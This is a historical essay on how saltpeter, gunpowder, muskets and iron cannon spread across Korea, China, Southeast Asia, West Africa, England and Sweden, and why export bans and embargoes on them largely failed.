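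According to London Korean Links, the Koreans could not get all the gunpowder they needed from China. They could easily find sulfur and charcoal at home, so making their own powder depended on getting saltpeter.

Choe, a minor official at the time, questioned Chinese merchants about the method until he met one who knew something about it. He took the man home and spent several weeks learning from him. He needed several more years to convince the government, which opened an office to make gunpowder weapons in 1377. *A Study of the Korean Historical Development of Explosives Technology* (Na and Son, 1979) dates the arrival of the Chinese method to 1374, which would fit this timeline. China could decide how much powder to send to Korea, but it could not stop a merchant from explaining how to make it.

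The Koreans then tried to keep the secret from Japan. Choe wrote the method down and left the book with his wife, to give to their son when he was old enough. The son, Choe Haesan, later improved powder and guns for the Joseon dynasty, which had replaced Goryeo. In 1426 the court banned saltpeter-making along the coasts nearest Japan, in case someone there taught the Japanese the method.

The ban may have kept the Japanese from learning to make saltpeter for quite some time, since Zheng still found no saltpeter-making in Japan in the 1550s, 130 years later. This is weak evidence that the ban worked, though, because the Japanese had little use for saltpeter until muskets arrived in the 1540s. After that they had good reason to learn how to make it, and traders from several countries might have taught them.

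### What the war of 1592 changed in Korea

When Hideyoshi's army landed in 1592, the Koreans had good cannon, especially on their warships, but the Japanese had far more muskets. *Reverse engineering as history and method* (Kang 2022) follows Korean craftsmen's efforts to understand and copy these muskets, which were of a Portuguese type. *Crafting Knowledge* (Kang 2020) describes how workers in the government's arsenals recorded designs in drawings, models and lists of measurements so that others could reproduce them. The military officers who supervised these workers later adopted the practice. Korea was using its own muskets before the war ended, and musketeers became the core of its army afterwards.

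That army needed much more powder than the old one. Korean makers had known how to produce saltpeter for two centuries, but they evidently could not produce enough, because they began looking for better methods. Kang's *Cooking Niter, Prototyping Nature* (2022) covers experiments from 1592 to 1635. Kang's talk *Saltpeter on the Move* traces how knowledge came from China and how Koreans combined it with their own trials. In 1635 the government published a handbook on a newly learned way of making saltpeter.

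The Koreans copied the musket in a few years but were still working on the saltpeter four decades later. A smith with a captured musket could take it apart and measure every piece, and he knew he had succeeded when the copy fired. But no one could tell from a lump of saltpeter what earth it came from, how long that earth had lain under a roof, or how much ash went into the pot. A maker who got a poor yield could not easily tell which step had gone wrong, as the Americans found in 1775.

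The Koreans also seem to have tried to get saltpeter from seawater during the war, which Sun discusses. This could not have worked with seawater alone, because even deep ocean water, which has more nitrate than surface water, contains only enough to make a few milligrams of saltpeter per liter. Boiling down a ton of it would yield a few grams, less than the saltpeter in a single musket charge. If anyone did get a useful amount by the sea, it must have come from the soil or from ash they added.

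### China's export bans

China was the nearest large producer of saltpeter to both Japan and Korea. It had more reason than most sellers to withhold saltpeter, because its customers in Japan included the pirates raiding its coast.

Ming law banned the private export of weapons and other military goods. By the late sixteenth century, selling saltpeter or sulfur to foreigners in any amount was a crime, and the leader of a smuggling group could be executed. The government could still supply an ally, as it had supplied Korea in 1374.

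The ban was very hard to enforce. Saltpeter grounds were scattered across much of China, so officials had no single center like Patna where they could control the supply. The coast was long, and some of the people meant to guard it did business with the smugglers. After 1567 the Ming allowed licensed merchants to sail from Fujian to Southeast Asia, though not to Japan. A merchant could then leave port legally for Luzon with saltpeter hidden on board, and Chinese officials could not control where it went from there.

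The Ming government tightened its controls when Japan invaded Korea. Xu Fuyuan, the governor of Fujian, ordered his officials to seize smugglers and Japanese ships, but he also asked the court to lift its general ban on sea trade. Doing both made sense because a ban on all trade gave honest merchants the same reason as saltpeter smugglers to avoid the authorities.

People also evaded saltpeter controls inside China, and they continued to do so under the Qing dynasty, which replaced the Ming in 1644. *The Illegal Trade in Saltpetre in Southern China* (Greatrex 2018) traces the black market through the eighteenth century and into the nineteenth. The Japanese historian Taniguchi finds that private individuals were making and hoarding powder and guns in the same period, although the state was supposed to control both strictly. With saltpeter traded illegally at home, the state had little chance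 of keeping it from foreigners.

### Vietnam and Siam

Smuggling was no easier to stop on the land frontier than on the coast. In 1444 the Ming minister of war, Wang Ji, complained that profit-seekers were smuggling weapons into what are now Burma, northern Thailand and the far south of Yunnan. Some had settled there and taught the local people to make them.

Guns had reached Dai Viet, the Vietnamese kingdom, by 1390. Champa, its southern neighbor, had invaded it about ten times in thirty years and taken its capital three times. That year a volley from Vietnamese handguns killed the Cham king, Che Bong Nga, in a naval battle, and his army retreated. Sun (2003), in *Chinese Military Technology and Dai Viet*, thinks the guns came from Chinese traders or deserters and that Dai Viet might well have lost the war without them. The guns mattered, but the gunners knew which of several hundred ships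 to aim at only because a Cham officer had changed sides and pointed out the king's.

Sun thinks guns of Chinese origin also helped Dai Viet conquer the Cham capital in 1471. Other historians put more weight on Vietnam's growing population or the weakness of the Cham state. According to the Ming official history, China learned gun techniques from Vietnam after invading it in 1406. Sun rejects the idea that guns originated in Vietnam, but accepts that the Vietnamese had improved them.

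Vietnam was still importing most of its saltpeter from China in the early sixteenth century, despite the Chinese ban. If these imports broke the ban, smuggled Chinese saltpeter must have been easier to get than local saltpeter.

Siam had saltpeter to export, so a Chinese ban could do it little harm and probably helped it, since Japanese buyers who could not get enough from China had to turn to Siam. But having saltpeter did not make Siam or the Mughal Empire a great gunpowder power. Huber found in the Dutch East India Company's records for 1658 to 1709 that Siam imported surprisingly few muskets. The king kept a monopoly on guns and stored them in royal armories. His soldiers used them mainly to put down revolts, and imports fell once revolts became less common.

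The Dutch saw many Chinese ships arrive in Siam, but their records don't mention any carrying weapons, which, like saltpeter, were illegal to export from China. The ban on weapons may have worked better than the ban on saltpeter. Low demand explains the absence at least as well, because King Narai, who ruled for the first thirty years of this period, rarely asked anyone for guns.

### Manila turns to India

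The Spanish in Manila, on Luzon, had more to lose than the Siamese, because they had to defend a colony across the Pacific from Mexico and got much of their saltpeter from China.

Tremml-Werner (2017), in *Marginal Players and Intra-network Connections*, shows how Manila coped when its saltpeter supply became unreliable. Trade between Manila and Japan had ended in the 1620s. After 1640, the Ming-Qing war disrupted trade with Fujian, and Portugal's revolt against Spain disrupted trade with Macau. Manila turned to the Coromandel Coast of India, more than 4,000 kilometers away, for saltpeter and other military supplies.

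Spain's own rules were almost as much of an obstacle as China's. The government in Madrid did not want Manila's merchants visiting other Asian ports, but the colony's officials got around this by saying that they were sending ships for saltpeter and powder. Madrid also banned English, French and Dutch ships from Manila. Armenian merchants, whom the Spanish treated as neutral, helped to get around the ban, and some ships that arrived under Armenian colors were carrying goods for the English or the French.

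Manila seems to have needed the saltpeter, and one governor wrote to Spain about it in 1702. But saltpeter was also a convenient excuse. An official who wanted to trade in Indian cloth could hardly say so, and no one in Madrid was likely to object to a voyage for gunpowder. Tremml-Werner does not estimate how much saltpeter the ships brought. It was probably expensive, since saltpeter from Coromandel cost far more than saltpeter from Bihar.

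### Sulfur for China

China depended on its neighbors for sulfur. It had been buying Japanese sulfur since the Song dynasty (960–1279), and the early Ming emperors needed more because their armies relied heavily on guns. Much of it came from the Ryukyu Islands, a small kingdom between Japan and Taiwan that could collect sulfur from its own volcanic island.

Ryukyu sent the sulfur as tribute, a form of official trade in which the emperor gave valuable goods in return. Far Outliers' *Ryukyu Exports to Ming China* (2025), an extract from a book by the historian Gregory Smits, puts the shipments at an average of 38,013 jin a year near the trade's peak in the 1420s and 1430s. A jin was about 600 grams, so this was roughly 23 tons, enough for about 140 to 230 tons of powder if sulfur made up between a tenth and a sixth of the mixture. The trade then declined slowly for most of a century and fell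 sharply in the 1520s.

China does not seem to have run short of gunpowder after losing most of this sulfur. During the Ming period, many more places began producing sulfur from pyrites. In 1564 the emperor allowed the central government and four local governments to buy about 10,000 jin of sulfur a year to make powder, around a quarter of what Ryukyu alone had once sent.

China needed Japan's sulfur for gunpowder and Japan needed China's saltpeter, but China was in the stronger position. Powder takes several times as much saltpeter as sulfur, so China had less to replace. China could also make its own sulfur with fuel and labor, without a long wait. Japan had to keep buying saltpeter from smugglers and distant kings, or wait for it to form under the floors of houses.

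## West Africa: muskets and powder both imported

Japan imported saltpeter but made its own muskets and powder. The states along the West African coast bought both ready-made from European ships, from the seventeenth century until Europeans conquered them at the end of the nineteenth. They had skilled ironworkers, and people farther inland knew how to make powder. Despite these states' reliance on imports, no seller managed to disarm them for most of that time.

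### The scale of the trade

Africans on the coast knew of gunpowder from their first contact with Europeans, but used little until flintlock muskets arrived in the seventeenth century. English ships brought 54,000 pounds of powder in 1698, about six times as much in 1750, and a million pounds a year in the last decades before Britain abolished its slave trade in 1807. Radburn puts the total from 1698 at 58 million pounds or more, or 12 percent of all the powder British mills made, though the share varied considerably over the period.

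| Period | Share of British powder sent to Africa |
|---|---|
| About 1700 | 5% |
| About 1750 | About 10% |
| 1786–92 | About a third |
| Last decade before abolition | About 8% |

These shares are approximate because Radburn estimates the mills' output from saltpeter imports. The share fell at the end mostly because the London mills greatly increased their output for the wars with France.

The number of guns is less certain. Inikori (1977), in *The Import of Firearms into West Africa 1750–1807*, estimates that 283,000 to 394,000 a year reached West Africa and about 50,000 more went to the coast around the Congo. He scaled up from English figures, assuming England supplied 45 percent of the guns. Richards (1980), in *The Import of Firearms into West Africa in the Eighteenth Century*, thinks this share is too low, because an unknown number of English guns were shipped from ports on the Continent.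 This probably matters more for estimating who made the guns than how many arrived. Richards also tentatively suggests that by 1730, 180,000 a year were reaching the Gold and Slave Coasts (roughly modern Ghana to western Nigeria). The average for the first half of the century was probably well below that, since Europe's major wars interrupted the supply.

African rulers and merchants paid for most of these guns by selling people into slavery. Powder made up only about 5 percent of the value of the goods that Europeans gave for captives. It became more important in the palm oil trade that followed. In 1822, a hundred tons of oil at Bonny, in the Niger delta, cost goods worth 17,500 bars, the local currency, and powder accounted for 10,500 of those bars.

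### Powder for the African market

Buyers on the coast wanted coarse powder, because the fine-grained powder that European soldiers preferred soaked up moisture in the tropics and was too strong for cheap musket barrels. British mills picked out the largest grains when sieving, dried them longer, and sold them as "African" or "Guinea" powder at about half the price of their best grade. One manufacturer admitted that the powder lacked "quickness or strength", but said it would "keep a long time". Ships' crews repacked it in kegs of one to twenty pounds.

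Powder that kept well gave buyers some protection against interruptions in supply, because they could store it. Buyers also had influence over the mills, because agents in Liverpool passed on African customers' opinions of the powder and the mills could adjust their methods.

The mills that Radburn studied sold around 90 percent of their output to the slave trade, so an embargo would have hurt them badly, as abolition did. The Low Wood works' sales at Liverpool fell from 4,459 barrels in 1807 to 845 in 1810–11, and it survived by selling to mines and quarries.

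### Why the coast did not make its own powder

Replacing just the powder West Africa imported from Britain would have taken about 320 tons of saltpeter a year, more than Sweden's whole system produced. In a climate like Bihar's, however, 460 to 1,250 families could have made that much.

The savanna and the Sahel, the dry belt along the edge of the Sahara, have such a climate, but the coast is too rainy. In 1796 the Scottish explorer Mungo Park met a man making gunpowder in the Sahel, at Sampaka in what is now Mali. He writes in *Life and Travels of Mungo Park* (Project Gutenberg) that people collected the saltpeter from the mud of dried-up ponds where cattle had stood. In the late nineteenth century the French officer Joseph Gallieni found that powder-makers in the western savanna used seven parts saltpeter to two of charcoal and one of sulfur, well within the European range. Drawing on Gallieni,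 Legassick (1966) writes in *Firearms, Horses and Samorian Army Organization 1870–1898* that the saltpeter and charcoal were local and the sulfur was imported.

White's *Firearms in Africa* (1971), the introduction to a group of studies from the University of London, concludes that Africans made very few guns but produced powder widely. A traveler of about 1820, cited by Fisher and Rowland in *Firearms in the Central Sudan* (1971), reported that the Arabs of the Sahara generally bought their powder from Tripoli, though some could make an inferior kind.

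Climate therefore explains why saltpeter did not form naturally on the coast, but not why coastal states lacked local powder. They could have built sheltered nitre beds, as people did in wet parts of Europe and Japan, or bought saltpeter from the north. Saltpeter from the north was expensive to transport because sleeping sickness killed pack animals in the forest, so people had to carry goods on their heads. A French traveler of the 1880s estimated that a loaded porter covered about 20 kilometers a day. If each carried 30 kilograms, 5,000 porters would have needed about three weeks to bring 150 tons of saltpeter 400 kilometers to the coast, a load that one barge could carry on the Ganges.

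Scarce sulfur was a smaller obstacle. The powder-maker at Sampaka got his from Moorish traders, who brought it from the Mediterranean. A camel could carry 150 kilograms of sulfur, enough for a ton and a half of powder, so the desert crossing raised the price without making the trade impractical. European ships could also have sold sulfur on the coast if there had been demand for it.

### Why smiths mended more guns than they made

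The lack of a cannon-casting industry matters even less, because powder needs no casting and smiths forge musket barrels. West Africa also had expert casters, of whom Benin's brassworkers are the best known. In the nineteenth century a few inland states cast cannon. Zinder, in modern Niger, may have made as many as forty, according to Smaldone's *Firearms in the Central Sudan* (1972), a reply to Fisher and Rowland's paper of the same title. Zinder's sultan sent two to his overlord in Bornu, whose smiths probably learned to cast their own by copying them. Wadai, in modern Chad, hired Turkish and Egyptian technicians.

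Fisher and Rowland cite an early twentieth-century Arabic account of smiths at Timbuktu who could repair firearms but not make them. Workers in Birmingham made every part of the imported muskets by hand, so smiths like these could repair them in the field with hand tools. Birmingham's advantage was its scale and division of labor. In 1850 it had 124 gunmakers and 368 subcontractors.

Cheap imports explain why Africans made few guns better than any shortage of skill does. Between 1680 and 1720, the price of guns on the coast fell sharply while the price of captives tripled. In 1682 Dutch traders gave two long muskets for a man. Richards also mentions rates of 24 to 32 guns, but found none that high from before 1700. The types of gun are unknown, so the two rates may not be comparable. A ruler who could get guns this cheaply had little reason to pay a smith to spend days forging one. White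 cautiously suggests that Africans made few guns because they did not need to.

Some evidence from elsewhere suggests that necessity would have made a difference. In 1907 two British gunmakers credited the arms industries of Kabul and of Fuzhou, in China, to Britain's refusal to let anyone ship guns there. They were campaigning against gun laws, so had a reason to make bans look foolish. But the American colonists and the German states had also given up making powder or saltpeter when imports became cheaper, which can be a sound choice.

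This explanation fits where West Africans made powder, which was inland, where imported powder cost more because it had to be carried there. But the inland climate was also better for saltpeter, so it is unclear from location alone how much was due to price and how much to climate.

Rulers may have preferred imports because a few landing places were much easier to watch than hundreds of villages boiling saltpeter, and whoever controlled the landing places could decide who got guns. This is plausible but hard to test without a king's order forbidding his subjects to make powder. Some states may also have been slow to adopt guns because they did not want them. In *Songhai's Fall*, Hardyway studies how scholars and smiths took part in adopting, adapting and rejecting guns in Songhai, the Niger empire that a Moroccan army with guns defeated in 1591.

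### Too many sellers

A coastal king who was refused powder by some Europeans could always buy it from others, so no single seller could disarm him by cutting off his supply and waiting. Willem Bosman, a Dutch merchant on the Gold Coast, described the problem in a book published in English in 1705. He knew that the guns the Dutch sold might one day be turned on them, but he wrote that if the Dutch stopped, the English, the Danes and the Brandenburgers would sell instead. If all the companies agreed to stop, private traders who ignored the companies' monopolies would supply as many guns as anyone wanted.

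Governments did not try very hard either. During the Seven Years' War, British officials seized a ship in the Africa trade. Inikori found in government records that merchants asked permission in March 1759 to export arms and ammunition to Africa "as usual", and that the government agreed. It did so while restricting the movement of powder at home.

Stopping British ships would not have kept British guns out of West Africa, because Farmer and Galton, a large Birmingham firm, also supplied the French and Portuguese merchants who traded there. British merchants bought some of their powder in Holland. The gunmakers competed as fiercely as the powder mills did. In 1752 one of Farmer and Galton's rivals proposed cutting the price of the cheapest guns for the African trade by 2½ percent and giving merchants a bigger discount for prompt payment.

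European wars were the closest thing to a general embargo, because shipping became dangerous and armies bought up powder. Africa took 18 percent of British powder output in peacetime but only 8 percent in wartime. These shortages ended when the wars did, and no one used them to coerce African rulers.

Buyers with only one seller were in a much weaker position than a king on the Gold Coast, who could choose among English, Dutch and Danish forts. In 1766 Bob Captain, a headman of the Creek people in south-eastern North America, asked his community what their guns would be worth if the British cut off powder and ammunition. He answered that they could throw the guns at their enemies, and that the guns would do "no more execution than a stick or stone". McCutchen (2023), in *What a Historical Analysis of Gunpowder Can Teach Us about Gun Culture*, quotes the speech and adds that British colonists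 also depended on imported powder, and that the deerskin trade required Europeans to keep selling it to Native hunters. Bob Captain was probably worried because France and Spain had given up their territories next to the Creeks in 1763, so the Creeks could no longer easily play one power off against another.

### Coastal states as gatekeepers

African states were more successful than Europeans at withholding guns, because buyers in the interior had fewer sellers to choose from. Dahomey conquered the port of Ouidah, on the Slave Coast, in 1727, and its kings then supervised trade there through their own officials. Asante, in the forest behind the Gold Coast, bought from the European forts and restricted the sale of guns and powder to the savanna states to its north. Those states relied mainly on cavalry, which was to Asante's advantage.

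Bonny was one of the largest importers of guns in West Africa but never ruled a large empire. Inikori explains that most of its guns went on to the Aro, who supplied most of the captives sold at Bonny.

This kind of control weakened when inland buyers found another route. In the nineteenth century, the Muslim states under the caliph of Sokoto, in what is now northern Nigeria, got most of their arms from European merchants at Nupe on the Niger. States farther east got theirs across the Sahara. Rulers in the region claimed a monopoly on guns, but some of their officials armed their own slaves with them, and in Bornu and Wadai a few of these officials became strong enough to defy the throne. Sokoto ordered its emirates not to buy guns from Rabih, a warlord to the east, but according to Smaldone, the emirate of Katagum bought them anyway.

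### The Brussels Act

European governments were dividing Africa among themselves, and each had reason to fear that its rivals' traders would arm the people it was trying to conquer. In July 1890, seventeen governments signed an act at Brussels against the slave trade, which also restricted firearms across most of tropical Africa, from 20 degrees north to 22 degrees south. Governments were to keep rifles and modern ammunition out of private trade, with a few exceptions under official control. Officials could still release flintlocks and ordinary trade powder from public warehouses, but not for regions where the slave trade continued.

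The signatories therefore wanted to keep Africans from getting better guns, not to take away the ones they already had, at a time when European armies were changing to repeating rifles. This also protected gunmakers in Birmingham and in Liège, Belgium, who could go on selling cheap muskets. The two gunmakers of 1907 claimed that Birmingham had made twenty million muskets for Africa. White thinks thirteen million is more accurate, with somewhat more than three million from Liège.

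Modern rifles still reached West Africa. The Ijebu, in what is now south-western Nigeria, bought arms from French traders to fight the British. Bai Bureh, who led a rising against the British in Sierra Leone in 1898, got his arms from British merchants.

Conquest probably did more than the treaty to reduce the trade. In Bosman's day Europeans held forts on a coast that Africans ruled, and any ship could land powder between the forts. By the 1890s the governments that had signed the treaty also held most of the ports and could put customs officers in them. Kings who had lost their coast had to rely on smugglers, whose goods had to get past colonial troops.

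### Samori's gunsmiths

Samori Touré, who built a large state on the upper Niger in what is now Guinea and Mali, fought the French on and off from 1882 to 1898. At first his infantry carried muskets, mostly from Freetown, the British port in Sierra Leone. After he signed a treaty with the French in the 1880s, he expected them to sell him modern weapons. Instead they began supplying repeating rifles to his enemy Tiéba, a neighboring king.

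Samori rearmed between mid-1891 and mid-1892, after the Brussels Act was signed but before it had much effect. Traders in Freetown sold him breechloaders, which take a ready-made cartridge at the rear of the barrel, and repeaters, which hold several cartridges at once. The French officer Péroz had once written that Samori's guns had no chance of hitting anything beyond thirty paces, but Legassick notes that Péroz later came under accurate fire at 700 yards.

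Samori also had more than 400 smiths, some of whom studied at the French armory at Saint-Louis in Senegal. Using hand tools, they repaired his imported rifles, built working guns from the parts of broken ones, and made complete copies of a French rifle. Witnesses disagree about whether this was the single-shot Gras or the Kropatschek, a repeater based on it. Smiths in Guinea still make firearms, and the official count probably misses many of them, according to Small Arms Survey (2024).

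The smiths could not match a factory's output. A popular history article from Sea Lion Press puts their production at about twelve guns a week. If that is right, they would have needed nearly fifty years to arm 30,000 men, about the size of Samori's army at its largest. France had mechanized its military gunmaking between 1855 and 1869 (Brun 2012, *La mécanisation de l'armurerie militaire*). According to Forgotten Weapons' *The 1874 Gras*, France produced more than four million Gras rifles in the decade after 1874, or about 7,700 a week.

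Ammunition was an even bigger problem. A musket needs only loose powder and a lead ball, and people in the savanna could make both, using imported sulfur for the powder. A modern rifle needs a brass case of exactly the right size with a small explosive cap in its base. Most of Samori's cartridges came from Spandau, in Germany.

When the French captured one of Samori's stores, they found 50,000 kilograms of powder, 70,000 cartridges and 80,000 cartridge cases. A Gras cartridge held about five grams of powder, so he had enough powder for ten million cartridges but cases for only 150,000. Some of the powder was surely for muskets, and the French may have overestimated the amount, but even a tenth as much would have filled far more cases than he had. Copying the rifle had left him dependent on factories for cartridges.

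In 1892 French troops began using the Lebel rifle against Samori Touré. It fired smokeless powder, which his powder-makers could not produce. He wanted Lebels but never got enough of them.

The French advance then at least partly cut him off from Freetown. He moved his state hundreds of kilometers east, and from 1893 finding new suppliers was one of his main concerns. Some arms reached him through the Ivory Coast and the Gold Coast along existing trade routes. He held out until French troops captured him in September 1898.

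## Casting cannon: English and Swedish founders and their foreign buyers

Samori's smiths could take a French rifle apart and copy each piece. A founder who captured a good cannon could measure it, but he could not learn from the measurements how its maker had dried the mold or which ore he had used. If he guessed wrong, he might not find out until his own gun exploded beside its crew. English founders learned to cast dependable iron cannon in the 1540s and led Europe in selling them cheaply. Their government tried, without much success, to control who got the guns.

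### From clay model to finished gun

A muzzle-loading cannon is a tube closed at one end and loaded from the other. *The Gun* (Ruffell 1995) describes how eighteenth-century founders made one in bronze. Their methods differed only slightly from those of the bell-founders who had turned to making guns in the fourteenth century.

1. The founder wound straw rope around a greased wooden spindle and built up a full-size model of the gun on it in clay and horse dung, drying each layer before he added the next. He made the model about 2.5 percent too big, because bronze shrinks as it cools, and finished it with a coat of wax.
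2. He covered the model with layers of fine clay and sand to form a mold, about three inches thick for a gun firing 24-pound balls, and braced it with staves and hoops.
3. He pulled out the spindle and the rope, then lit a fire underneath to melt the wax and free the rest of the model. He attached a separate mold for the closed end, or breech.
4. He fixed a core down the middle, an iron bar coated with clay and slightly narrower than the finished bore.
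5. He stood the mold in a pit beside the furnace, breech downward, rammed earth around it and ran in the metal. He filled it past the muzzle, which gave the gun an extra length on top called the dead head. Bubbles and impurities rose into the dead head, and metal from it filled the gaps as the gun shrank.
6. After about a day he dug up the gun, broke off the mold, sawed off the dead head and bored the hole out to size.

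Each mold made only one gun, so a mistake at any stage could waste all the work. The core caused a lot of trouble because, if it moved during pouring, the bore came out crooked and the barrel was thinner on one side. Boring did not always correct this, because the tool tended to follow the existing hole. In 1747, some European founders began casting guns solid and drilling out the whole bore, and British founders followed in 1774.

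Before accepting a gun, inspectors used a pole tipped with wire points to feel for holes inside the bore. They then "proved" the gun by firing it with well over its normal charge of powder.

### Bronze bulged and iron burst

Gunners preferred bronze guns because a weak one usually bulged when it was test-fired, whereas a weak iron one burst. Bronze can stretch a little before it breaks. Cast iron contains so much carbon that it hardly stretches at all, and a small flaw can split the whole barrel.

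Phosphorus or sulfur from the ore or the fuel made cast iron more brittle. If the iron cooled too fast, its carbon stayed in a hard, brittle compound instead of separating out as soft flakes of graphite. Damp in the mold turned to steam and left holes in the metal. Bronze founders had some of the same problems, but bronze tolerated them better.

Bronze was forgiving only if the founder got the alloy right. *Shipboard cannon found off the Swedish coast may be the oldest* (2023), from the University of Gothenburg, describes a small fourteenth-century gun that a diver found near Marstrand, on Sweden's west coast. Its copper contained about 14 percent lead and very little of the tin that good gun bronze needs. Lead does not dissolve in solid copper, so it forms soft specks that weaken the metal, and the researchers think the gun would probably have cracked under heavy use. Staffan von Arbin,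 who led the study, concludes that the founder did not understand his alloys.

The founder may also have been saving money, since lead was cheaper than tin and makes the metal easier to pour. Either way, he had no trouble getting materials. The copper came from what is now Slovakia, and the lead probably from England or the Polish-Czech border. (The gun still had a charge in it when it sank, so somebody was prepared to fire it.)

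Good bronze was expensive. Awty (1987), in *A Cast-Iron Cannon of the 1540s*, finds that in 1531 founders charged 10 shillings a hundredweight, or £10 a ton, just for the work of making a bronze gun. A finished iron gun cost £10 a ton in both 1549 and 1598. Cossart puts the full price of bronze guns at three to four times that of iron ones, which would be £30 to £40 a ton, most of it for the metal.

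### The parson's furnace at Buxted

Early in his reign Henry VIII bought most of his bronze guns from Flanders, which left him dependent on the goodwill of its Habsburg rulers. In 1514 his government leased a site for a foundry in London. By 1529 a Frenchman, Peter Baude, was casting guns there alongside two English brothers named Owen, and the Arcano family, from Cesena in Italy, set up a second foundry nearby.

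Ironmasters in the Weald, a wooded district of Sussex and Kent, had already cast some iron guns in the first decade of the century. These loaded from the back and had a separate chamber for the powder. If the chamber screwed in, the heat of firing made it swell, so the crew could not unscrew it until it cooled. If it was wedged in place, a loose wedge could weaken the shot or injure the crew.

The solution was to cast iron guns in one piece, like bronze ones. William Levett, a parson who ran an ironworks at Buxted in Sussex, did this with help from the king's founders. The chronicler Holinshed dated the first of these guns to 1543, and most historians have accepted that, but Awty shows that Levett could have made very few before the end of 1544. That October, Sir Anthony Knyvet, who was fortifying Portsmouth, complained that he didn't have enough guns for even half the place. In July 1545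 the Privy Council, the king's inner circle of ministers, told Levett to send Portsmouth whatever guns he had ready.

From August 1545 to December 1546, the government ordered payments of about £1,149 to Levett for guns and shot. At £10 a ton, that would have bought about 115 tons.

One gun from the start of this work survives, a twelve-sided saker (a medium gun firing balls of five or six pounds). It carries Henry's initials and the letters AK. Awty suspects that Arcangelo Arcano designed it in the autumn of 1544, because it closely resembles a bronze gun by his father. The letters could also stand for Anthony Knyvet. The muzzle is missing. Awty suggests that the founder made the dead head (the extra metal cast beyond the muzzle) too short or ran out of iron, since the gun needed 1,400 or 1,500 pounds and Wealden furnaces of the time seem to have held not much more than 1,120. The gun still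 passed its test firing. Arcano left for Scotland in November 1544, so Awty gives Baude most of the credit for starting regular production.

Awty and Whittick (2002), in *The lordship of Canterbury, iron-founding at Buxted, and the continental antecedents*, trace the method further back to Jülich, a duchy in western Germany, where founders in 1539 and 1540 were casting iron guns upright in pits lined with staves. They suggest that the method reached Normandy in 1540 and the Weald in 1543 because Francis I of France and Henry VIII had each made an alliance with the Duke of Cleves, who also ruled Jülich.

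The dates fit, but Henry's friendship with Cleves had cooled by 1543 because he had ended his marriage to the duke's sister Anne three years earlier. A craftsman who crossed from Normandy on his own initiative seems at least as likely as one sent under the alliance. Baude could have contributed too, because he already knew how to make molds for long bronze guns.

### Ore or molds?

Historians have disagreed about why the Weald succeeded where others had failed, and Awty summarizes the two main explanations. Carlo Cipolla, in a 1965 book on guns and sailing ships, thought phosphorus in the local ore made the iron tough. Rhys Jenkins, writing in the 1930s, credited new ways of making molds. He also stressed the shape of the guns, which were long and narrow like bronze ones, whereas founders in Germany, France and Italy had used cast iron for short, wide pieces.

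Jenkins has the better case. Wealden ironmasters had been using the local ore for decades, including for the unsatisfactory guns of the 1500s. The ore did not change in 1543, but the method and the people did. Phosphorus also tends to make iron more brittle, though it makes the molten metal runnier, which may have helped it fill a long mold without leaving holes. Founders around Liège and in Sweden later made good guns from other ores. Ore could still matter to a founder who was learning, since he might follow the right method with the wrong iron and not know why his guns burst.

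### Who bought English guns

Merchants wanted iron cannon before navies did. Iron guns were heavier than bronze ones and had a reputation for overheating and bursting in a long fight, but they were cheaper. Merchant captains expected few long fights and cared a great deal about price.

According to Cossart, the Weald had one founder of iron guns in 1546 and about ten in the 1570s, who ran nineteen furnaces between them. English output was 500 tonnes in 1575, enough for about 760 sakers, and doubled by the end of the century. The antiquary William Camden, quoted in Lloyd's *Sussex Guns*, wrote in 1586 that the ironmasters cast "much great ordnance" to "their no small gain".

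The English worried that Spain would get these guns and use them against England, and exporters needed a licence. The government seemed well placed to enforce this, because nearly all the guns came from one small district and a blast furnace was hard to hide. One at Chingley was about 5.5 meters square, with a waterwheel more than three meters across (Wealden Iron Research Group, 2006). By 1594, according to *‘England's Vulcan’* (2023), a chapter on English artillery supply, only six or seven working Wealden furnaces could supply guns. (Cossart's nineteen may include furnaces that only occasionally cast guns.) The Browne family then built what the chapter calls a cartel, which left officials with even fewer people to watch.

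The guns still reached foreign buyers. In 1585 Philip II of Spain seized 47 merchant ships from northern Europe in the ports of Andalusia. His officials counted 422 guns on them, more than nine tenths of which were cast iron. Spanish merchants were buying iron guns too. In 1600 and 1601, while Spain was at war with England, the officer who tested guns for Spain's Atlantic fleets checked 439 iron guns and 103 bronze ones. When a law of 1605 required each merchant ship on the Atlantic route to carry at least two bronze guns, the shipowners of Seville complained about the cost.

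Founders around Liège were also making iron guns in large numbers by then, so not all of these came from England. But English iron guns are the most common kind that archaeologists find on merchant ships of the late sixteenth century, including Dutch and German ones.

Export control had two weaknesses that better policing would not have fixed. Merchant ships needed guns for defense, so customs officers had to let some cannon leave port, and a captain could then sell his guns abroad. Cannon also lasted, so one successful smuggling run armed the buyer for decades.

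The government could act fast when it wanted to. In November 1620 the Privy Council learned that Stephen Aynscombe, who ran Pounsley furnace in Sussex, had cannon at Lewes ready to ship to Portugal, which the king of Spain then ruled. The Spanish ambassador, Gondomar, had a licence for 100 guns, but the council suspected that someone had taken a royal seal to Lewes to make the papers look official. It ordered the sheriffs to seize the guns and put out the fire in Aynscombe's furnace. The sheriffs found 79 guns, and Aynscombe fled abroad. James I pardoned him the following July, and by 1622 he was back in business and had sold his goods at Tower Hill in London.

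Tim Cornish, who tells the story in the Wealden Iron Research Group's bulletin, thinks the accusation was false. The English hated Gondomar, who was planning a Spanish marriage for Prince Charles, and Cornish doesn't believe the story of the stolen seal. He may be right, but Aynscombe had smuggled guns before, and the pardon could owe more to Gondomar's friendship with the king than to Aynscombe's innocence. Either way, James had apparently licensed 100 cannon for the country that the controls were supposed to keep them from. His son Charles I took a share in the business when the royal gunfounder, John Browne, sold large numbers of guns to the Dutch.

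### Dutch money and Walloon workers in Sweden

English controls did not bind founders trained around Liège. In the 1620s the king of Sweden brought in Louis De Geer, who came from there, to develop an iron-gun industry. De Geer was at least as important for his investment as for his expertise, though Cossart describes him as a hired expert. Evans and Rydén (2007), in *Baltic Iron in the Atlantic World in the Eighteenth Century*, count him among the Amsterdam businessmen whose money drew about 1,200 Walloons, French-speakers from the southern Netherlands, to Sweden between 1620 and 1655.

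Most of these migrants settled around the Dannemora mine, north of Stockholm, where they forged bar iron. Over 35 years, fewer than 600 can have gone anywhere else, including the cannon foundries. Sweden already had ore, forests for charcoal and streams to drive the bellows, so a small number of skilled people and a lot of Dutch capital were enough to create a rival to the Weald.

Sweden soon became the main exporter of iron cannon and remained so through the eighteenth century. Awty says English cannon dominated western European markets for almost a century, which would take the English lead to about 1640. For sales, that seems about right, or perhaps slightly too long, given how early De Geer started. England never had a monopoly for nearly that long. Two of the eleven cast-iron sakers at Portsmouth in February 1547 were from Flanders, and Levett had made the other nine.

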